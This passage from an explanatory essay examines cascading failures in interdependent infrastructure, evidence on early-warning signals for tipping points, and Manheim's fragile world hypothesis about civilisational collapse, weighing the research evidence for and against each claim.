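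Backup power makes the collapse less abrupt, because a communications node with its own battery does not depend on the grid. The networks still collapsed suddenly when 80% of nodes depended on a partner, but they declined gradually, like a single network, when only 10% did.

### The Italian blackout of 2003

Buldyrev and colleagues illustrated their model with the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003. It left about 55 million people without power, some for up to 18 hours, according to Swissinfo. In the illustration, which Havlin and colleagues reproduce, one power station fails and four communications servers lose power. Three more servers then lose contact with the main network. This shuts down more power stations, and the failures continue until more than half of the system is out.

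The maps of the two networks were real, but the researchers assumed that each server drew its power from the nearest station. Havlin and colleagues call the picture a cartoon of a typical cascade. It shows what the model does on a map of Italy and does not reconstruct what happened that night.

Investigators described a different sequence. At about 03:00, Italy was importing around 7,000 megawatts, a quarter of its demand, according to a Hong Kong government summary of their reports. Johnson's analysis of the blackout describes how a Swiss line running at 86% of its capacity heated up, sagged towards nearby trees and disconnected. Operators tried and failed to reconnect it. Italy had cut its imports by about 300 megawatts by 03:21, ten minutes after a phone call, according to the *Annual Report 2003* of UCTE, then the association of European grid operators. At 03:25 a second line touched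 a tree. The remaining lines into Italy then overloaded and disconnected almost simultaneously.

The investigators' two main causes were the failure to reconnect the first line and the Swiss operators' slow reaction, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. Communication problems may later have made the blackout worse inside Italy, but overloaded lines had already cut the country off. The blackout is therefore weak evidence for the model.

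In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) tested how realistic the model was. In simple network models, a failure spreads to neighbouring nodes, but in a power grid the next line to fail may be hundreds of miles away. Korkali and colleagues simulated the 2,383-node Polish grid, connected part or all of it to a communications network, and made 5% of the nodes fail at random.

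In the simple model, every added connection between the power and communications networks made collapse more likely. In two of three models with realistic power flows, added connections made the grid safer, because the control centre could detect overloaded lines and reduce the flow before they failed. Added connections did harm in the third model, where losing a communications node immediately shut down the power equipment attached to it. Korkali and colleagues consider that case unrealistic, since engineers normally fit backup batteries.

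In a separate test of the grid alone, realistic power flows made the decline more gradual than in a simple contagion model, although the grid was also more vulnerable overall. Sudden collapse is possible, as in the supply-chain model of Elliott and colleagues, but two systems that depend on each other will not necessarily collapse suddenly.

### Slower recovery before a tipping point

A system might still show warning signs before it shifts suddenly into a different state. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) proposed in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that these signs may be similar in ecosystems, financial markets and the climate. The best known is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances.

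In the simplest version, a fraction *φ* of any disturbance remains after one day, and a new random shock is added:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *φ* *x*ₜ + shock

As the system approaches the tipping point, *φ* rises towards 1. Each day then resembles the one before more closely (its autocorrelation rises). New shocks also arrive before earlier ones have faded, so the variance (a measure of how widely the system fluctuates) grows in proportion to 1/(1 − *φ*²).

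| Share of a disturbance left after a day (*φ*) | Days to recover halfway | Variance, compared with the daily shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 6.6 | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 69 | 50 times |

An observer could in principle measure this slowing down without knowing how the system works. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions this requires. The system has to drift slowly and steadily towards the tipping point, the random shocks have to be small and simple, and the observer needs plenty of good data. A large shock can push a stable system past the tipping point without any slowing down beforehand. The method could not have predicted a failure like the CrowdStrike outage, which came from a single faulty file.

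### Signals found by looking back

Researchers have often looked for warning signals in systems already known to have collapsed. Kefi (2013) noted that most of this work had used models with a catastrophic shift built in. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed how this can mislead. Its title refers to a California trial in which an expert put the chance of a random person matching the culprit's description at less than 1 in 12 million. The conviction was later reversed because a low chance of an innocent person matching does not make a person who matches likely to be guilty.

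Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept every condition constant, so the population never moved closer to a tipping point, but 266 of the simulated populations died out by chance. Before these collapses, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more than in the simulations as a whole. A chance slide towards extinction is a run of changes in the same direction, which looks much like slow recovery. Anyone who studied only the collapsed populations would have concluded that rising variance and autocorrelation were reliable signs of an approaching tipping point.

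A method that fitted a specific model of an approaching tipping point did not make this mistake in any of the 266 cases, though Boettiger and Hastings do not claim that it is immune. They prefer experiments that follow many copies of a system, including those that survive. They also found in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) that the signals can be unreliable even when a system meets all the theory's assumptions, because a more sensitive alarm catches more real events but also gives more false alarms.

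The Iberian blackout is a recent example of this problem. *At the edge of Donsker's Theorem* (2025), a paper on statistical methods, analysed an hour of grid frequency recorded in Freiburg, Germany, on the day of the blackout. It reports anomalies just before the collapse and suggests that they might serve as an early warning. But the hour was chosen because it included the blackout. A fair test would count how often similar anomalies appear in the thousands of hours without a blackout.

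### Stock markets before crashes

Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) also looked at the quiet periods in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*. They studied three American stock indices, one German and one British, including 115 years of daily figures for the Dow Jones. Before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, variance rose strongly but autocorrelation showed little or no trend, so the markets were not slowing down as the theory of critical slowing down predicts.

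The Dow Jones had 16 episodes of strongly rising variance. Five came before the four major crashes, four came before smaller crises, and seven were not followed by a crisis. Rising variance preceded every known crisis, which is a better record than most methods have. But it came anywhere from three months to five years ahead, and an investor who sold every time would often have sold when no crisis followed.

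Guttal and colleagues think the markets crashed because shocks grew, not because the markets lost their ability to recover. Danielsson and colleagues, by contrast, linked banking crises to years of unusually low volatility. The two findings could both hold if calm years encourage borrowing and markets become unsettled in the last months before a crash. A regulator would then have to treat both falling and rising volatility as warning signs, and few periods would be free of them.

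### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Tests of warning signals on real ecosystems have been discouraging. The review *Tipping points and cascading transitions* describes an analysis of 126 long records of plants and animals in lakes and seas. Only 9% of the results for variance and 13% of those for autocorrelation were correct warnings, while about half were false alarms. It also cites an analysis of more than 200 studies. Their results were mixed, and nearly all the failures relied on critical slowing down alone.

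*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compared ten honey bee colonies. Five had heavy mite infestations and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature in each hive every 20 minutes. On the scale used earlier for banking-crisis signals, where 50% is chance, variance scored 53% and autocorrelation 38% at telling the two groups apart. Average temperature scored 66%.

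Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the hives that collapsed, but they also rose in healthy hives. Someone who knew the outcome could still have found the trend convincing. In computer simulations of a colony, the signals took about 1,600 days to become statistically reliable, and within one year they never became reliable and stayed that way. Ten hives are too few to settle the matter, but the study compared survivors with failures, as Boettiger and Hastings had asked.

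Another approach compares different parts of a network at the same moment instead of following one measurement over time. *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics* tested this on 35 simulated networks. Some warning signals worked very well under some conditions and poorly under others, so users would need to know what kind of system they had before choosing a signal.

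Machine learning has produced the strongest results so far. In *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network called TipPFN on millions of simulated examples. When also given two past episodes from the system being assessed, TipPFN averaged 84% across 15 datasets, most of them simulated, compared with 57% for rising variance. Without any past episodes, it averaged 66%. Several of the researchers work for a company that develops methods like TipPFN.

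Results on real data varied widely. Given two past episodes as examples, TipPFN scored 83% at predicting the extinction of water flea populations. It scored 51% on epileptic seizures and 52% on a laboratory system that breaks into oscillation, although the laboratory result improved when the researchers supplied more suitable examples. In one recording from a power grid, it detected instability two minutes before the failure that led to a blackout became apparent. Two minutes may be enough for automatic equipment, but the gas plant that Spanish operators called on in 2025 needed an hour and a half to start.

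Du Plessis and colleagues report that deep learning detectors can give earlier warning than critical slowing down but are prone to false alarms on systems unlike those in their training data. This seriously limits their use for rare disasters, because a system that has never collapsed provides no example of collapse to learn from. Simulated examples worked well for the water fleas, but they can replace real ones only if the simulation includes the weakness.

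A mediocre alarm can still be useful if the response is cheap. A £1 million precaution that prevents a £100 million loss is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 1%, but if the precaution costs £50 million, the chance has to be above 50%. Du Plessis and colleagues want forecasts to state a time limit, such as the next 20 years, so that people can check them and compare the cost of acting with the cost of waiting. Proverbio and colleagues think that even an unreliable warning could help a beekeeper if it came a month early.

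### Nobody sees the whole system

A warning sign is useful only to someone who can measure the right thing. In the Italian blackout, each operator could see its own lines, but the danger came from how the countries used them together. The overloaded line was in Switzerland, and much of its load came from Italian demand. Frank Vandenberghe, who chaired the investigation, said that Europe was using its grid "for situations for which it was not built", meaning large cross-border sales of electricity. The Swiss energy office, SFOE, argued that the investigators had identified only the trigger and not the underlying cause.

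The same gap appears in other cases. Car makers knew their paint suppliers but not the single factory that supplied them, and the relay check that Albustami and Taha designed could not assess most plants from transmission data alone. Some of the missing information exists but is scattered among firms that have commercial reasons to keep it private.

The figures managers see mostly describe ordinary performance. A service that works 99.9% of the time could be down for 44 minutes every month, or for three and a half days once every ten years. In the second case, the monthly reports would show no downtime in 119 months out of 120. A manager comparing the two services would probably prefer the second until the outage, but a hospital that can cope without its records for 44 minutes may not cope for three and a half days.

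### Known dangers and hindsight

In many of the cases, however, somebody did see the weakness. NASA's engineers had photographs of missing foam, and high voltage had repeatedly disconnected plants in Spain. A report by Italy's energy regulator, ARERA (2004), compares the failures in the blackout of 28 September 2003 with similar ones on 8 September 2000. The European Commission's research centre, JRC, reviewed the 2003 blackout together with others from the same summer and autumn and found a common pattern in which a trivial event, such as a line touching a tree, combined with existing problems. Better detection will not help much when people already know about a danger but need a reason to act, or someone with the power to make them.

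Warnings are easy to find after a disaster, which weakens this argument. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how the war had ended rated that outcome as more predictable than those who were not. An investigator who searches the files after a disaster also knows the outcome, and is looking only at a system that failed, much as a researcher might study only populations that collapsed.

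Suppose engineers at a large company raise 500 safety concerns, each of which would cost £1 million to fix, and one of which would lead to a £300 million disaster if ignored. Fixing them all would cost £500 million, more than the disaster, yet afterwards ignoring that one concern looks inexcusable. If a £5 million review could narrow the list to 50 serious concerns, including that one, fixing those would cost £50 million and be well worth it. A fair judgement depends on whether people could have told the important warning from the others with what they knew at the time.

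By that standard, the foam and the Spanish overvoltage were not hard to pick out, because both had happened repeatedly and had already caused damage. The shared dependence on one pigment factory is a better example of a hidden weakness. The fault in CrowdStrike's software falls between these cases, because a routine check would have caught it but no earlier failure had drawn attention to it.

### Stress tests, maps and deliberate failures

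A stress test estimates the effects of a severe but plausible shock. It can be run without knowing how likely the shock is, which avoids the problems of short records and heavy tails. Testing several sizes of shock is especially useful. If a bank would lose £1 billion when house prices fall by 10%, £3 billion at 20% and £9 billion at 30%, its managers know that harm grows faster than the shock and roughly when losses start to rise more steeply. But a stress test covers only the dangers and reactions that its designers include. The Bank of England's 2018 test, for example, left out the repo borrowing that caused most of the trouble for pension funds in 2022.

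Mapping a network can reveal shared suppliers, single points of failure and regions that depend on one line. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* applied its method to Italy's power and communications networks and found that they could resist total failure, although parts of them were very vulnerable. A map can also help compare designs. Korkali and colleagues tested five network layouts, and the simple and realistic models ranked them in nearly the same order. But the two kinds of model gave different answers about whether connecting the grid to a communications network was dangerous, because a map shows that two things are connected but not what the connection does. A map also goes out of date whenever a firm changes supplier or a programmer adds a dependency.

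Deliberate failure trials can find connections that nobody had mapped. Around 2010, engineers at Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off the company's own servers at random during working hours, so that faults appear when staff are there to respond. Such trials work best on systems made of many replaceable parts, and they mostly test small failures. Switching off one server in a hundred would not have exposed the weakness in Microsoft's gateway, which appeared only under heavy load with 14% of capacity missing.

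Larger trials would reveal more but are harder to justify. Governments will not black out a country to test whether the grid can be restarted, so operators practise on simulators and small sections of the grid. A trial can also cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. The 1986 Chernobyl explosion happened during a test of whether the reactor's turbine could keep the cooling pumps running after a power cut.

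## The fragile world hypothesis: could civilisation as a whole become too fragile?

After the blackouts, crashes and shortages described earlier, people could get help from places that still worked. The fragile world hypothesis concerns a failure so widespread that little outside help would be left. Manheim proposed in 2020 that if technological development continues indefinitely, the systems civilisation depends on will become so fragile that some shock will almost certainly cause complete collapse.

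Manheim was responding to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at policing and global cooperation. Manheim's version does not require a black ball, because white and grey ones can accumulate until civilisation depends on too many of them.

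The claim that collapse is nearly certain over an unlimited period is weaker than it sounds. If the yearly chance of collapse stayed at 0.1%, the chance of at least one collapse would be 63% over 1,000 years and more than 99% over 5,000, even if nothing became more fragile. But if people halved the yearly risk every century, the chance of ever collapsing would be about 18%. The long-run danger therefore depends on whether technological development raises or lowers the yearly risk.

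### A system that needs every part

Manheim starts with a simple model of a system that stops if any one of its *N* parts fails. If the parts fail independently, and part *i* fails with probability *F*ᵢ, then

chance that the system fails = 1 − (1 − *F*₁) × (1 − *F*₂) × … × (1 − *F*ₙ)

If a system needs all 100 of its parts to work, and each part independently has a 0.1% chance of failing in a year, the system's chance of failing that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. That is about 95 times the chance for any one part. Substitutes and repairs greatly reduce this risk.

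| Design of the 100-part system | Chance of failure in a year |
|---|---|
| No backups | 9.5% |
| Every part has an equally reliable, independent backup | 0.01% |
| The same, but one failure in ten also disables the backup | 1% |
| No backups, but staff repair 95% of failures before the system stops | 0.5% |

Manheim's main example is farming. An old family farm needed people to run it, a blacksmith and draft animals, and if it lost one of these, it could often borrow from neighbours. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips and software on remote servers. If the servers go down, a dairy farmer may not know how much feed is in stock, and neighbours who use the same software can't help. Manheim thinks the risk is probably not yet critical. The hypothesis would hold only if substitution and repair fell behind as systems grew.

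### Will efficiency keep winning?

Manheim makes three assumptions about individual systems and accepts that the hypothesis fails if any of them is false. One is that new technology will continue to make at least one critical system, such as agriculture, communication or transport, more efficient but less resilient. This is a modest requirement, since one system would be enough if the others could not function without it.

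Food is a plausible candidate for this kind of fragility. Wheat, maize, rice and soybeans provide 57% of the calories in the human diet, according to Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, write that a small number of companies and countries dominate production. This concentration has greatly increased output but leaves the world more exposed if a main crop or supplier fails.

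Manheim contrasts such systems with ecosystems, where several species can often do the same job. Programmers usually replace duplicate pieces of code with a single shared one. The program then has fewer errors, but any error in the shared code affects everything that uses it. Manheim also points out that global markets are consolidating, so competition between firms may not produce the variety that evolution produces in nature. More generally, Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that competition rewards what helps an individual firm, whether or not it helps the whole system.

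But the trend is not universal. Packet switching made communication cheaper and more robust, and wind and solar plants that control voltage may do the same for Spain's grid. The assumption is plausible for some critical systems, but nobody has shown that it will hold indefinitely.

Manheim also assumes that society will not become so rich that slack costs almost nothing. In a future that the engineer Eric Drexler calls "Paretotopia", resources grow faster than demand and robustness becomes easy to afford. The economist Robin Hanson, by contrast, describes a future in which simulated human minds compete until little surplus remains. British and American banks thinned their capital buffers for 150 years while both countries grew richer, which suggests that wealth alone does not create slack. But regulators demanded larger buffers after 2008, so a society can choose to pay for slack if it has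 a strong enough reason.

The remaining assumption is that some weaknesses will stay hard to find. In 2018, researchers announced Spectre, a group of security flaws in computer processors. The affected processors came from competing companies, but all saved time by guessing which instructions would come next. A buyer who had carefully chosen two suppliers could still have had the same flaw in both.

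Better tools, such as mathematical proofs that software does what its designers intended, could make weaknesses easier to find. Engineers could then add backups only where they were needed, which would be cheaper than adding slack everywhere. This would undermine the hypothesis only if people acted on what they found, and they may not. NASA knew that foam was breaking off the Space Shuttle's fuel tank during launches, but kept flying.

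### Rarer but larger failures

Collapse also requires failures to be rare enough for complexity to build up between them. Frequent failures reveal a weakness while people can still replace the faulty system with an earlier version. If a failure comes much later, the system may be four or five versions past the last safe one, and other systems may by then depend on it.

Manheim concludes that moderate spending on safety can be dangerous because it makes failures less frequent without eliminating them, so the system becomes more complex and more closely connected before the next failure. Suppose a network gains ten dependencies a year, and every failure forces its operators to start again from a simple design. If safety spending reduces failures from one every five years to one every 20, the network will have gained 200 dependencies by the time it fails, instead of 50.

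| | Without the spending | With the spending |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies when a failure comes | 50 | 200 |
| Average yearly harm, if harm is proportional to dependencies | 10 | 10 |
| Average yearly harm, if harm is proportional to their square | 500 | 2,000 |

In the first case, failures are four times as large but average harm stays the same. In the second, the safety spending quadruples average harm. So the argument works only if harm grows faster than complexity, and it assumes that people simplify a system only after it fails.

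Manheim offers no measurements to support this argument. The closest evidence is the OPA power-grid simulation, in which suppressing small blackouts made large ones more common. That result depends on the model's assumption that lines gain capacity only after blackouts. Commercial aviation is a counterexample. Airlines learn from reports of small errors, and accidents have become rarer without becoming increasingly destructive. But the harm from a plane crash is naturally limited, unlike the harm from a power-grid failure. Safety spending is less likely to backfire if some of it goes towards limiting how far a failure can spread.

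### Is there a way back to simpler technology?

A society that could return to older methods might suffer badly without collapsing. Manheim argues that returning to them is becoming harder, because people throw away old equipment and skills disappear when workers retire. Old software often runs only inside a program on a newer computer, so it depends on the technology it might have to replace.

Moersdorf and colleagues estimated what would happen to harvests if electricity failed around the world and most industry stopped. Possible causes include a severe solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, coordinated cyber-attacks, or a pandemic so deadly that essential staff stayed at home. Recovery could be slow, since replacing a large transformer takes 12 to 24 months.

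They used data on present-day farms worldwide to work out how yields vary with fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil. They then predicted yields without modern supplies. In the first year, with farmers rationing what remained, predicted yields fell by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks ran out, they fell by 35% to 48%. Losses reached 75% in parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia, while most African countries were less affected.

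Such losses could cause famine on an enormous scale, but they would still leave more than half of the staple harvest. People could also eat much of the maize and soybeans that now feed animals. However, the model covers only crop production, not whether anyone could transport the food to cities. Moersdorf and colleagues also lacked the data to include the loss of improved seed varieties, so they say they have probably underestimated the losses.

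The results suggest that a return to simpler farming is still possible, though it would bring substantial losses. They also give some support to Manheim's concern about the future. The predicted losses are limited partly because some farms use few industrial supplies. If those farms modernise without keeping older methods available, a later failure could do more damage.

### Synchronous failure and polycrisis

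A single failed system might not bring down civilisation, so Manheim's last condition is that failures trigger each other or share a cause. Manheim cites a study of consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms in which 12% to 13% of direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further up the chain.

Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Synchronous failure*, describe how crises in different systems might coincide. They point to three long-term trends: human activity is growing relative to natural resources, connections are becoming denser and faster, and technologies and institutions are becoming more alike. Stresses build up slowly until they exceed a system's capacity to cope, and the system then changes abruptly. If several systems reach this point together, their crises can combine and spread through global networks.

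Homer-Dixon and colleagues use 2008 as an example. Oil rose from $90 a barrel in January to nearly $150 in June, partly because cheap credit had fuelled growth and therefore demand for oil. They suggest that expensive petrol then helped set off the financial crisis, because many Americans with fragile finances had bought homes far from their work. When the crisis reduced demand, the oil price fell by almost $100 in three months.

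Food prices had also nearly doubled between 2006 and mid-2008. Expensive energy raised farming costs, rich countries were promoting biofuels, and several producing countries banned exports to protect their own supplies, which pushed world prices up further.

The evidence that the financial crisis drove down the oil price is stronger than the evidence that petrol prices triggered the crisis. American house prices had begun to fall well before petrol prices peaked, and Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about what triggered the crisis. The 2008 crisis also shows that a global crisis can be stopped, although stopping it took the largest coordinated central-bank intervention in history.

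More recent writers use the word "polycrisis" for crises that become entangled in this way. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) limits the term to crises in several global systems that affect one another and significantly worsen humanity's prospects. The systems can share a stress, one can trigger trouble in the next, or each can keep making the others worse. Critics object that the world has seen overlapping crises before and does not need a new word for them. But the definition at least excludes crises that merely happen at the same time, which matters when researchers try to count polycrises.

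In *Dynamics of the polycrisis*, Delannoy, Verzier and colleagues (2025) examined records of shocks in 175 countries between 1970 and 2019. They divided the shocks into six categories, including climate, conflict, the economy and technology, and counted the pairs that struck the same country in the same year. The number of pairs rose until 2000 and then levelled off or fell in every region.

This contradicts the idea that shocks have coincided more and more often, but the count cannot show whether one shock caused another. Better reporting can also raise the count sharply. If officials in a country record six kinds of shock instead of three, the number of pairs rises from three to 15. Delannoy and colleagues think more systematic reporting after 2000 may explain why the rise stopped. They did not measure how severe the shocks were, so their results are little help in judging whether failures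 are becoming rarer but larger.

### How a hazard becomes a catastrophe

Arnscheidt and colleagues define a global catastrophe roughly as the death of at least 10% of humanity, and argue that researchers have concentrated too much on hazards such as asteroids or nuclear weapons. The outcome also depends on how vulnerable the world is and how far its reactions amplify the damage. For example, the worst effects of climate change may come from conflict, famine and mass displacement rather than from heat itself.

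Like loans between banks, trade between countries can absorb small shocks but spread large ones. Arnscheidt and colleagues compare this to tying together 100 ladders that lean against a wall. Each ladder is then less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

Arnscheidt and colleagues also describe latent risk, which is a danger that does no harm until conditions change. If governments cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, they would create a risk of very rapid warming if the spraying suddenly stopped. An unrelated catastrophe that stopped the spraying could therefore cause a second one. The researchers provide a framework for finding such connections, but they do not estimate how likely a global catastrophe is.

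### Evidence against inevitable collapse

Natural disasters kill far fewer people each year than they did a century ago, even though the world's population has roughly quadrupled. Forecasts, transport and medicine have saved many lives, and all rely on the connected systems that worry Manheim. The fall in deaths is good evidence that technology has made ordinary disasters less deadly, but weaker evidence about collapse, because connections can protect against small shocks while making large ones worse.

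That reply could make the hypothesis untestable if its supporters took both rising and falling deaths as consistent with it. Manheim's assumptions suggest better tests. Researchers could measure whether farms, hospitals and water companies can run for longer without outside supplies than they could 20 years ago, and whether separate regions are becoming less dependent on the same suppliers. If both are true, the hypothesis would look much less likely.

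People have also replaced essential supplies quickly. When Japan cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber in 1942, American manufacturers learned to make synthetic rubber and met most of the country's needs within about two years. After Russia reduced its gas deliveries in 2022, European countries soon made up for most of the lost gas by importing from elsewhere and using less.

Both recoveries relied on industries and trading partners that still worked. Homer-Dixon and colleagues argue that such help will become scarcer as the world becomes a single, tightly coupled system. They accept that crises can lead to innovation, but do not claim to know whether people's growing ability to solve problems will keep up with the growing problems. The Covid pandemic was a partial test, since it struck nearly every country. It caused great harm, but most places kept their food, power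 and communications. It did not test how countries would cope with a long worldwide loss of electricity.

A global breakdown might not be permanent. Arnscheidt and colleagues define global collapse as a rapid change to a state in which the world can no longer meet most people's basic material needs, and say it is unclear whether humanity could recover. Rebuilding industry might be harder than building it the first time, because people have already burned most of the fossil fuels that were easy to reach. Metals would be easier to find, since survivors could salvage them from ruined cities. Small, isolated groups might die out if they had too few people to cooperate effectively, but human extinction would require much more than an initial collapse.

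The number of conditions is another reason for caution, because someone can find each one plausible and still reasonably doubt the conclusion. If Manheim's three assumptions about single systems and three conditions for collapse each had an 80% chance of being true, and were independent, the probability that all six hold would be only 26%. They are probably not independent, because dense connections both hide weaknesses and help failures spread, so the true figure could be higher.

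The evidence supports the claim that growing dependence on shared systems could make some global disasters worse. It does not show that collapse is nearly certain or that it would be permanent.

### Policing, governance and spare capacity

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world, and Manheim explains which of them would also help a fragile one.

| Measure | Against a dangerous invention | Against accumulated fragility |
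|---|---|---|
| Restricting technology | Useful for particular dangers | Useful if it slows the growth of dependence |
| Changing people's motives | Limited help, because one attacker may be enough | No help |
| Preventive policing | Essential for some dangers | No help |
| Global governance | Essential for some dangers | Useful |

Policing and better motives do not help with fragility, because people can cause it without breaking the law or meaning any harm, as when an engineer removes an unused backup.

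Bostrom rejects a complete halt to technological development as unrealistic, and thinks a permanent one would itself be a disaster. He prefers to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Manheim's proposal is similar, but whether to delay or speed up a technology would depend partly on what else relies on it. A satellite navigation system may be harmless in itself but dangerous if ships, farms and telephone networks all stop without it. Manheim wants more funding for technologies that increase resilience, and more attention to how the failure of each new technology could affect the wider system.

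Arnscheidt and colleagues recommend building backups for critical infrastructure, dividing systems into parts that can work separately, and maintaining a variety of ways to respond to a shock. They also want governments to set up central offices responsible for global risks. But they warn that any institution created to manage a complex system becomes part of it and could make matters worse.

The two kinds of protection can conflict. Bostrom suggests that governments could limit DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA. This would make it harder to build a dangerous virus in secret, but it would also make laboratories around the world depend on the same few suppliers. Governments would therefore need to keep spare capacity or an independent backup in case one failed.
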